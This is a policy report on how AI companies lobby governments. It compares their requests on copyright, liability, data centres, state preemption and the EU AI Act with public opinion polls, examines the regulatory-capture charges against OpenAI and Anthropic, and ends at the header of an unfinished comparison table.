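In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan and received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Companies that disagree about safety mostly agreed about copyright. Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the government to protect developers' freedom to train models on copyrighted works. He wrote that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such works and American developers could not. Google's submission made largely the same points (ETCentric, *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws*, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz complained that "legacy media companies" were "waging war" on the use of their data (quoted in PYMNTS, *AI Regulations*). AI Progress (2025), a coalition, defended existing copyright law on behalf of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft,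 OpenAI and others.

The public has thought less about this subject. In a 2024 Pew survey, 54 percent of American adults said AI programs that generate text and images should credit their sources, 14 percent said they should not, and about a third were unsure. Credit is a much smaller demand than payment or permission, so the result does not show what most people think about a licence fee.

Companies also asked for protection from lawsuits. Lehane proposed giving companies that joined a voluntary federal testing programme "liability protections", including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Google argued in its submission that a developer often can't see how customers use its model and shouldn't be held responsible for their misuse. *America crafts an AI action plan*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, described the companies' comments as "long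 wishlists of risks they do not want to be liable for". Polls cover liability much less than pace, and even if people generally wanted companies held responsible, that would not settle whether the developer or its customer should pay for a particular accident.

### Jobs and data centres

In Pew's paired surveys, 64 percent of the public and 39 percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. More than half of the public was extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with a quarter of experts. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting American workers ranked about as high as human control among priorities for government.

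On jobs, OpenAI's 2025 submission focuses mainly on training and proposes, for example, tax-favoured savings plans for people who want to become electricians or AI researchers. Anthropic's 2026 proposals go further and include wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger safety net (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). All of these measures would help workers adapt to automation or compensate them for it, rather than prevent it. "Protecting workers" in the AP-NORC question could mean either preventing automation or helping the workers it affects.

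The clearest conflict is over data centres. OpenAI's submission asked for special zones where developers could get permits faster, possibly with a national security waiver from environmental review. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their own area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, while 7 percent were strongly in favour. Fewer people, 53 percent, opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opponents of data centres mostly mentioned water, electricity and pollution, and supporters mostly mentioned jobs.

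Other polls give quite different numbers. RealClearPolling, in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, cites a Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a new data centre in their area and only 28 percent opposed it. More than a third took neither side, whereas nearly everyone in Gallup's poll took one. Support in the Politico poll fell to 23 percent if the centre added 5 dollars to the monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added 50. Many people evidently start with a weak opinion and change it once they hear about a cost.

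The Annenberg center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49 percent in a survey ending in March to 61 percent in a June and July survey of 1,320 adult citizens. All three polls asked about a person's own area. A homeowner can object to a data centre nearby and still want the country to have more of them, so these figures show more about planning permission than about national policy.

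### State laws

OpenAI's position on state laws has changed. In March 2025, Lehane complained that states had 781 AI bills and asked for federal preemption of those on frontier model security. By September 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane was endorsing four more California bills and wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. Anthropic would accept preemption only if Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Andreessen Horowitz wants the federal government to regulate the market for models and the states to police harmful conduct. Its *Setting the agenda for global AI leadership* warns that even a handful of differing state laws could make it hard to sell AI products across state lines.

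Whether the public agrees with Andreessen Horowitz depends on the choices a pollster offers. When the Annenberg center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government. The Fox News poll offered more options, and voters split among the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent). In 2025 the practical choice was whether to cancel state laws before any federal law existed, and people who prefer federal leadership do not necessarily want that.

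### How much a legislator can learn from polls

Some poll answers don't measure what the question was meant to measure. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. In February 2026, the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. The presidency had changed hands in between, so many people were probably judging the president. The gap between the parties also varies from poll to poll. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" in the AP-NORC poll, but only 5 points more likely to say "too quickly" in a YouGov (2026) poll a few months earlier.

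Many respondents also know little about the subject. About half of American adults do not use chatbots, according to Pew. The public is more pessimistic than experts about jobs in general, but only 33 percent expect truck drivers to lose jobs to AI, compared with 62 percent of experts. Few people could have a considered opinion about a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Legislators can therefore learn from polls that voters want more caution and would accept some drawbacks to get it, but not where to set a threshold or who should run a test.

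In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34 percent across the countries. A company that wants lighter rules may be further from public opinion in the United States than in much of the world.

### What companies and citizens write to governments

Public consultations allow a more detailed comparison, because people choose what to write about. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on proposed US federal rules, sorted them by the writer's main concern. Economic matters were the main concern in 63 percent of industry comments, and safety was the main concern in 39 percent of comments from labour unions. Individuals' concerns varied the most. These figures cover federal rulemaking generally, and a company that writes about costs may not object to the rule's purpose. But they suggest that an official who reads mostly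 industry comments will learn a lot about costs and less about anything else. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that industry comments in AI consultations also cite less evidence than those of most other groups.

The people who respond to government consultations on AI are a small and unusual part of the public. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined consultations in three countries and concluded that policymakers were not really listening to citizens' concerns. In Australia, 161 individuals responded, 47 of them anonymously, along with 106 firms and 30 trade associations. Individuals were the largest group, at 36 percent, but 161 people can't represent a country of about 27 million. They have thought about the subject, which people in a representative poll have hardly done, but they speak mainly for themselves.

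### Interest, belief and social circle

Industry leaders might want different rules from the public because the public's preferred rules would cost them money, because they sincerely hold different beliefs about AI, or because they spend their time with people unlike the rest of the population.

Financial interest best explains industry leaders' positions on copyright. Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about the dangers of AI, yet Anthropic and Meta belong to the same copyright coalition, and both need large amounts of text to train models. Financial interest is also consistent with the positions of Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that some start-ups have no lawyer on staff to deal with complicated rules.

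Commercial interest explains leaders' positions on safety less well. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all train large models, but they disagree about whether the government should supervise them. Anthropic is asking for the government to have a power that could block Anthropic's own products. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to sell shares to the public that year, a costly decision if made only for appearances. Still, Berkowitz points out that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. OpenAI's change of mind about state bills could likewise reflect safety concerns or self-interest. Its models had become more capable, as Lehane wrote, but Congress had also become more hostile.

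The effect of social circle is harder to isolate. Among Pew's experts, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure was 56 percent, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. If men and women had been weighted equally, about 50 percent of experts would have been positive, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39. The shortage of women therefore explains perhaps a sixth of the gap. Income, education and place of work could explain more.

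David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). Most of the entrepreneurs favoured higher taxes on the rich, which would cost them money, but they were unusually hostile to regulation. Stanford computer science students, who did not yet have companies to protect, leaned the same way compared with biology students. This is good evidence that outlook matters as well as money, although the survey predates ChatGPT and did not ask about AI safety laws.

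A better test would compare people who are equally knowledgeable about AI but have different financial stakes in it. Pew's surveys come close. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) found that 60 percent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at companies. The two groups held similar views of the government's ability to regulate. Working at a company may have made experts more trusting, but people who distrust AI companies are also less likely to join one. Surveying the same people before and after they changed jobs would separate these explanations.

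The most useful evidence of whether executives are sincere would be private. If a company's lobbyists oppose in closed meetings a rule that its chief executive supports on television, sincere belief is a poor explanation for the public support. An executive is probably sincere if they keep the same position after selling all their shares, or if they held it years before it became profitable. However, a founder may have chosen a business to suit an existing belief, in which case their financial interest and their belief will always support the same position.

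### When preferences conflict

Gilens and Page's study is the best-known attempt to find out whose preferences prevail. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, and recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries.

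The preferences of average citizens, considered alone, predict policy fairly well. But average and affluent citizens usually want similar things (the correlation is 0.78), so Gilens and Page put all the groups into one statistical model. When average citizens' support rises from its lowest to its highest level and the other groups' positions stay the same, the predicted chance of a policy change rises by only about 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The equivalent increases are 76 points for affluent citizens and 56 for interest groups.

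Critics reply that this model overemphasizes rare disagreements between the rich and the middle class. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans wanted the same outcome on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) used simulations to show that the model tends to underestimate average citizens' influence because their preferences overlap so much with those of the affluent.

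Gilens answered a similar criticism by calling this "democracy by coincidence". Average citizens may often get what they want, but if that depends on richer people wanting it too, they have little power of their own. This is a fair point about power, but the near-even split on the 185 questions suggests that the affluent win much less reliably than the model implies. The study's affluent citizens were at the 90th income percentile, with household incomes of roughly $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so their influence is a poor guide to that of someone like Zuckerberg. The findings on interest groups are more relevant to AI companies, and the overlap between what average and affluent citizens want does not account for them. In Gilens and Page's data, the positions of business groups had a slightly negative correlation with what average citizens wanted.

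Most voters and several frontier AI developers say they want a law that requires safety testing, so passing one would be weak evidence of either side's power. A waiver from environmental review for data centres would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI has asked for it and most people in Gallup's poll oppose having data centres nearby.

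## Do large AI companies ask for regulation to keep out competitors?

When a company asks for a law that most voters also want, critics often suspect that it expects the law to hurt its rivals more. Altman faced this suspicion after a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, where he proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licences. He was less definite in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a "crucial threshold". Registration would tell officials who is training a powerful model, but only licensing would let them forbid it.

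AIwire's *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) reports that some experts applauded the idea and others disdained it. People outside the companies also wanted similar rules. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, testified beside Altman and called for a safety review before AI systems are widely released, like the one for new drugs.

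In an essay that June, Andreessen replied with the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the legal shops closed. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's theory to AI in much the same way. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open models, which anyone can download and run.

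These critics had their own interests, since Andreessen and Ng both invested in start-ups and Meta was giving its models away. If a financial motive discredits Altman's proposal, it also discredits their objections. It is more useful to ask how such a rule would affect competitors and what the companies did afterwards.

### Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

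Amodei (2025) answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a Californian law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Amodei pointed out that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The argument about customers is weaker, because an AI company could easily want more start-ups that use its models to build products such as accounting software, and fewer that compete with it by training their own.

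The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and that Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei responded to Baker in a post, writing that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks then warned that a new regulator would resemble a DMV, the type of state office that issues driving licences in the US, and that developers would have to wait for approval of their models while Chinese competitors would not.

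Kahn mostly sides with Amodei, and observes that San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them, although chains find it easier to comply. The comparison is loose, because developing frontier AI, unlike opening a restaurant, takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, an expense that already keeps most firms out. A rule's effect on competition depends on how much it adds to that expense.

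### How a safety rule can hurt a small rival

Economists call the suspected strategy raising rivals' costs. A company accepts a cost because the same cost does more damage to its competitors.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a law makes every AI developer spend 5 million dollars a year on tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a firm with revenue of 10 billion dollars, but half of revenue for a start-up with 10 million, which would probably close. Suppose also that such start-ups would together have taken 1 percent of the large firm's sales, or 100 million dollars, on which the firm makes 30 percent profit. By driving the start-ups out, the law saves the large firm 30 million dollars in profit and costs it 5 million. The firm would roughly break even if the law protected 17 million dollars of its sales.

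There is evidence that regulation can harm small firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which *Law Proofing the Future* cites, found that after the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the arrival of new ones fell by half. But large technology companies had lobbied against that regulation, so, as with the Dodd-Frank banking reforms, the harm to small firms does not show who wanted the rule.

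### What a threshold changes

If the invented law applied only to firms with more than 500 million dollars in revenue, the large firm would still pay 5 million dollars and the start-up would pay nothing, so the law would slightly favour the start-up. Among the firms it covered, though, smaller ones would still pay a larger share of their revenue. A firm just above the threshold would pay 1 percent, 20 times the large firm's rate, though that probably wouldn't put it out of business.

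A revenue threshold would exempt a new laboratory that had raised 2 billion dollars from investors but sold nothing, even if its model were as dangerous as any other company's. A threshold based on computing power or capability would cover that laboratory, which is better for safety but closer to what Altman's critics feared. Altman's proposed licence would have exempted small start-ups but covered the competitor a leading company most wants to stop, which is the one about to match it.

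Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that fixed thresholds for models cover more firms over time, including small ones that may be unable to comply. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs 100 million dollars today would cost 25 million in four years, and many more companies could afford one. Ball would therefore regulate frontier companies as a whole instead of individual models.

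Thresholds do less to address the complaint about open models. Ball notes that a developer who releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, often cannot monitor how people use the model or ensure that they keep its safeguards. A law requiring either would cost a closed developer some money but might prevent an open one from releasing its model. LeCun and Ng therefore have a better case against such laws than Sacks does. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, which an open developer can also do.

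### What the companies did next

If OpenAI had wanted a licence mainly as a barrier, it should have wanted it more as its competitors improved. Instead, when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he praised American entrepreneurship and urged the country not to "make a silly mistake", according to Fortune (2025). AINews reported that Lehane wrote to California's governor that August, asking him to avoid rules that might drive AI start-ups out of the state. The letter did not name SB 53, which already exempted start-ups. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the letter misleading. OpenAI had also lobbied the European Union not to classify its GPT models as high-risk. In 2026 it asked for mandatory federal testing, but without a power to block a release.

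The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, concludes that companies were "pro-regulation" in 2023 and changed their position as political power shifted. This explanation fits OpenAI's record better than a settled plan to exclude rivals does. OpenAI may still have wanted rules that it could meet and others could not.

Anthropic has been more consistent. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company gave a stricter Californian bill only cautious support in 2024, after amendments it had helped to shape. It was later the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, according to The Decoder. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition, or even be accused of it. The exemption for smaller companies may therefore have been partly a defence against critics like Sacks,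 but it still protects those companies.

The exemption does not answer one version of the charge. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that dominant firms promote their own practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that competitors who work differently will struggle to comply. SB 53 requires safety protocols, and Anthropic had published its own two years earlier. However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar documents, and the cost of writing one would hardly matter to a company the size of Meta.

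In 2026 Anthropic proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models, which could do much more damage to a competitor. But in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's own Fable 5 model, so the company has little reason to assume that officials would use such powers only against others.

The laws legislators have passed are not much like the one critics feared in 2023. SB 53 places its main duties on companies above the revenue threshold, although a smaller company that trains a frontier-scale model must also report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, whatever the developer's revenue. Neither law requires a licence of the kind Altman proposed.

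### The danger of weak law

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that keep out competitors. The positions of the largest companies lend this some support. Meta and Nvidia would gain more than almost anyone from rules that only rich firms can afford to follow, yet they and most of the industry's trade associations oppose new safety rules.

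The belief that a country must regulate less to win the AI race also encourages weak laws. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that many policymakers have accepted it since 2022, even though AI's security dangers require stronger rules. Companies often argue that their country must regulate less to compete with China. But governments have their own reasons to fear falling behind China, so the spread of this belief is not good evidence that companies caused it.

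A weak law can leave the public less safe than no law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models AI development as a game in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist business adapts it to a particular use. In this model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. This is probably because the developer leaves safety work to the specialist, who is now legally required to do some. Adequate standards for both companies improve safety and performance, because each can count on the other's effort.

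This result is a reason for caution about proposals, such as Andreessen Horowitz's, to regulate the uses of AI but not its development. It comes from a theoretical model, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs. The model also suggests an innocent reason for a company to ask for regulation, since a developer may welcome a duty that also binds the businesses that adapt its AI model.

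### Safety work as an argument against law

Sacks accuses companies of using safety to get more regulation, but Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use it to get less. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing software undermined copyright law. Wu distinguished technologies that help a company avoid existing law from those that help it change future law.

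Synthetic data, which a computer generates to imitate real records, is one of their examples of avoidance. Privacy laws generally apply when a company collects information about identifiable people. A company that trains a model on synthetic records can argue that the law does not apply because it generated the data instead of collecting it. Encryption can serve a similar purpose, since a messaging service that cannot read its users' messages has little to hand over when a court demands them.

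Safety tests are an example of the second kind. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, and promise to add safeguards when that happens. But they also describe the science of testing as too young for detailed legislation. Amodei made this argument about California's 2024 bill, and OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of AI risk evaluation was "nascent". Yew and Judge think the two claims support each other, because confidence in the tests makes voluntary promises look sufficient and the immaturity of the science justifies more research and a longer wait for law.

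The two claims are compatible, however, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's own engineers and still be a poor basis for a fine, particularly if researchers expect to replace it within a year. Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques fail to protect people. Their examples show how a technique can affect the law, which is easier to establish than why a company adopted it.

Their discussion of open models complicates Ng and LeCun's account. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to state explicitly that the AI Act did not cover open-source software, arguing that such software was essential to innovation. The final Act exempted it, with some exceptions. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought similar exemptions in California. Large companies might use regulation to suppress open competitors, but they can also use openness to avoid being regulated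 themselves. Many small developers also wanted the European exemption, so it may not have resulted from Google's request.

### From the risk of capture to fewer laws

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), whose abstract appears on Longterm Wiki, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture because technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. That definition covers a licence requirement that keeps out competitors, but not the defeat of a good bill, because a company that defeats a bill hasn't used a regulation. Anyone who adopts the definition will therefore tend to see the danger in passing laws but not in failing to pass them.

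Metcalf concludes that legislators should be cautious. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* goes further and treats capture as one of several reasons to write very few laws for particular technologies. Dickinson would rely mainly on courts and on general law about fraud, contracts and injuries.

Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own law before voters could approve the initiative. They relied partly on wording and guidance from lobbyists, who softened the requirements. According to a state assessment, small firms would bear a disproportionate share of compliance costs. Technology companies then lobbied the new enforcement agency, which depended on them to explain how the law would work in practice.

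Yet Dickinson also acknowledges that the Act expanded people's rights over their data and encouraged other jurisdictions to consider similar laws, and says that regulation is not futile. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the real choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". The companies would presumably have preferred no privacy law, and although the Act was weaker than the proposed initiative, Californians still gained something from it.

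The invented safety rule from the start of this subject shows why a risk of capture is not enough to reject a law. The rule was worth 2 billion dollars to the country without capture and 0.7 billion with a moderate loophole, but it lost 0.2 billion with a severe one. Even if companies were certain to secure one of the two loopholes, the rule would still be worth passing, on average, unless the chance of the severe one was above about 78 percent. A smaller benefit or a larger loss could change that conclusion. For example, if a licensing scheme kept out a future competitor with a much better product, the loss could be large and nobody would see it.

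Industry can influence Dickinson's alternative too. AI companies have asked legislators to limit their liability in court, and a rich defendant can afford more lawyers than most people it injures. Courts also usually act after the harm is done. That may be good enough for defamation by a chatbot, but compensation would be of little use after a disaster that killed thousands of people or bankrupted the company responsible.

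Ball shares some of Dickinson's doubts about a central regulator but proposes a different remedy, in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Companies that joined voluntarily would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Competition might limit each certifier's power, but it could also tempt certifiers to compete by being lenient. Yew and Judge recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to rate them generously. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing in this way.

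The risk of capture is therefore more useful for deciding what kind of law to write than for deciding whether to write one. It is a strong argument against a licence with vague criteria, because officials who depend on the leading companies for advice would decide which new competitors to admit. It is a much weaker argument against a law that requires only companies with more than 500 million dollars in revenue to publish test results.

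## How did companies change the European Union's AI Act?

The AI Act took more than three years to write, and companies sent officials papers at almost every stage. Many of these papers are now public because journalists and campaigners requested them under freedom-of-information laws. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has published the most. The papers show what companies wanted, but they are weaker evidence of why the law changed, because governments, officials and other lobbyists were arguing over the same clauses.

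### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use. It would ban a few uses, such as scoring people's trustworthiness from their behaviour. Systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing would count as "high-risk" and have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before anyone could sell them. Most other AI would face few duties or none.

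This scheme had no obvious place for a model without a particular purpose. A language model can write a poem or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which it will be used for. The proposal left such general-purpose systems out. According to minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), the Commission left them out because the law regulated only high-risk uses and so did not need to define general-purpose systems. Companies had lobbied on the first draft too, but mainly for the right to assess their own high-risk systems.

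In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed duties for developers of general-purpose AI. These were lighter than the high-risk rules, and developers would have checked their own compliance. Google complained to the Commission that the plan "completely shifts the burden" to developers. Microsoft told the Czech government, the next chair, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. The US government also warned the Czechs in a paper that risk-management duties for every such developer would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible.

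Some of the lobbying went through other organisations. BSA, a software association that Microsoft created in 1988, promoted a letter against the new rules. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its small-business members not to sign it, because the duties would fall on them instead. Allied for Startups signed the letter. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, although it says they have no voting rights.

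In its December 2022 position, the Council kept general-purpose AI in the law but told the Commission to work out later which rules should apply. This postponed the rules by at least a year and a half, although the companies had asked for general-purpose AI to be excluded.

### OpenAI's paper

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent the Commission and Council a seven-page paper, which TIME obtained and published in June 2023. OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*).

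OpenAI wanted officials to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It argued that a requirement to label AI content would be enough. It also asked to be allowed to update models for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment. Finally, it wanted exceptions in education and employment so that software that drafts job descriptions or exam questions would not be classified as high-risk.

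The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. It also had an exemption that could cover systems that only assist a human decision. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties group. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

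This text was only the Parliament's position for the trilogue, although Perrigo calls it final. OpenAI's paper had not settled the question in Parliament. In March 2023, six months after OpenAI sent it, the two members who led the work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed making systems like ChatGPT high-risk if they wrote complex text without human oversight. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counts 67 meetings between members and lobbyists on AI that month, the most in the period it covers. By June the Parliament had instead created a category of "foundation models", models that others can adapt to many uses, with separate duties.

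OpenAI supported the new category. But centre-right members had opposed the high-risk label too, and their parties had already proposed putting most duties on whoever adapts a model to a risky use. The companies may have persuaded these members, or the members may have already agreed with them.

### Meetings and budgets

Members of the Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to mid-October. Two-thirds were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten was with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings, of which 84 (87 percent) were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. A later report by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gives industry's share as 78 percent for 2023, perhaps because it covers the whole year. All such counts are incomplete because only the members of the Parliament in charge of a law had to report their meetings,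 and diplomats in the Council did not have to report any.

The technology industry's annual budget for lobbying the EU rose from 97 million euros in 2021 to 113 million in 2023. SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than 35 million euros lobbying the EU in 2025. That sum includes lobbying on issues other than AI, and it is well below what the same companies spent in Washington.

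### The trilogue of 2023

The companies' requests became much more detailed once the trilogue began. Negotiators worked from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's text and one for the draft agreement. Meta sent governments a 134-page document in the same format, using the fourth column for its own wording of dozens of articles and its reasons. On 13 October, four days before the press reported a plan for the most capable models, Microsoft circulated an "updated position" on that plan. It must have had a source inside the talks, which is not surprising given that 27 governments were taking part.

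The most serious objection came from France, Germany and Italy, which circulated a joint paper in November 2023 calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with no penalties at first. They argued, as Google and Microsoft had, that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. That month, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reported that the Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting over the issue and that the whole Act's future looked uncertain.

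Two European start-ups had been lobbying for much the same thing. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers, state secretaries and the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. In papers obtained by the German watchdog LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should cover applications and not models. Mistral AI, founded in Paris that spring, had only 22 employees but met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act within about ten weeks.

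Mistral's best-known lobbyist was Cédric O, an adviser and shareholder who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. While in office, O said at a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that made European rules different from American ones. In 2023 he helped launch an open letter from 150 European companies opposing the Parliament's text, and wrote that the text's rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. His shares in Mistral reportedly earned him 23 million euros.

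O's change of position matches his financial interest, but the Parliament's text was also stricter than any proposal under discussion when he spoke in New York. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that France's transparency authority had forbidden O to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in technology companies, but it does not report any finding that he broke these conditions. French senators criticised his role.

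Stanislas Polu, who founded another French start-up, Dust, gave the clearest testimony that this lobbying worked. After he and Mistral's representatives dined with President Emmanuel Macron, Polu wrote that, for the first time in his life, he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next. Polu may have exaggerated his own importance, and he did not identify the announcement in that remark.

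### Lobbying or industrial policy?

France and Germany might have taken this position without being asked, because both wanted an AI industry of their own. Germany had that ambition before the meetings. In April 2023, an internal economy ministry memo recommended making the ministry more "visible" in AI. The memo shows that officials wanted to be associated with the technology, but it gives little indication of which clauses they would oppose.

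The French case is more informative, because France had itself proposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022. It was chairing the Council at the time and was supposed to broker a compromise, so the proposal may not have reflected its own preference. But by late 2023 France was leading the opposition to a similar idea. In between, the French start-up Mistral was founded and raised 105 million euros four weeks later. Industrial policy probably explains why the government was so willing to listen to Mistral, which could then point out the duties it thought would hurt. Google had made the same argument in 2022, when France had no national champion to protect, and had not persuaded the government.

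American companies also gained from this opposition. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that many people involved in the talks thought American lobbying faded towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work". In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested 15 million euros. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front. The timing invites suspicion, but the investment was only a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first month, and the company had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

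### What the law contained

The institutions reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, and the three governments did not get self-regulation. Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

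The Parliament had wanted all developers of foundation models to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. The compute threshold limited risk duties to models trained with the most compute. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model in that tier in March 2024. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable". As training runs have grown, the unchanged threshold has come to cover more models.

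The papers that Corporate Europe Observatory and Perrigo obtained make it possible to compare requests with results.

| Request | Companies | Result in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
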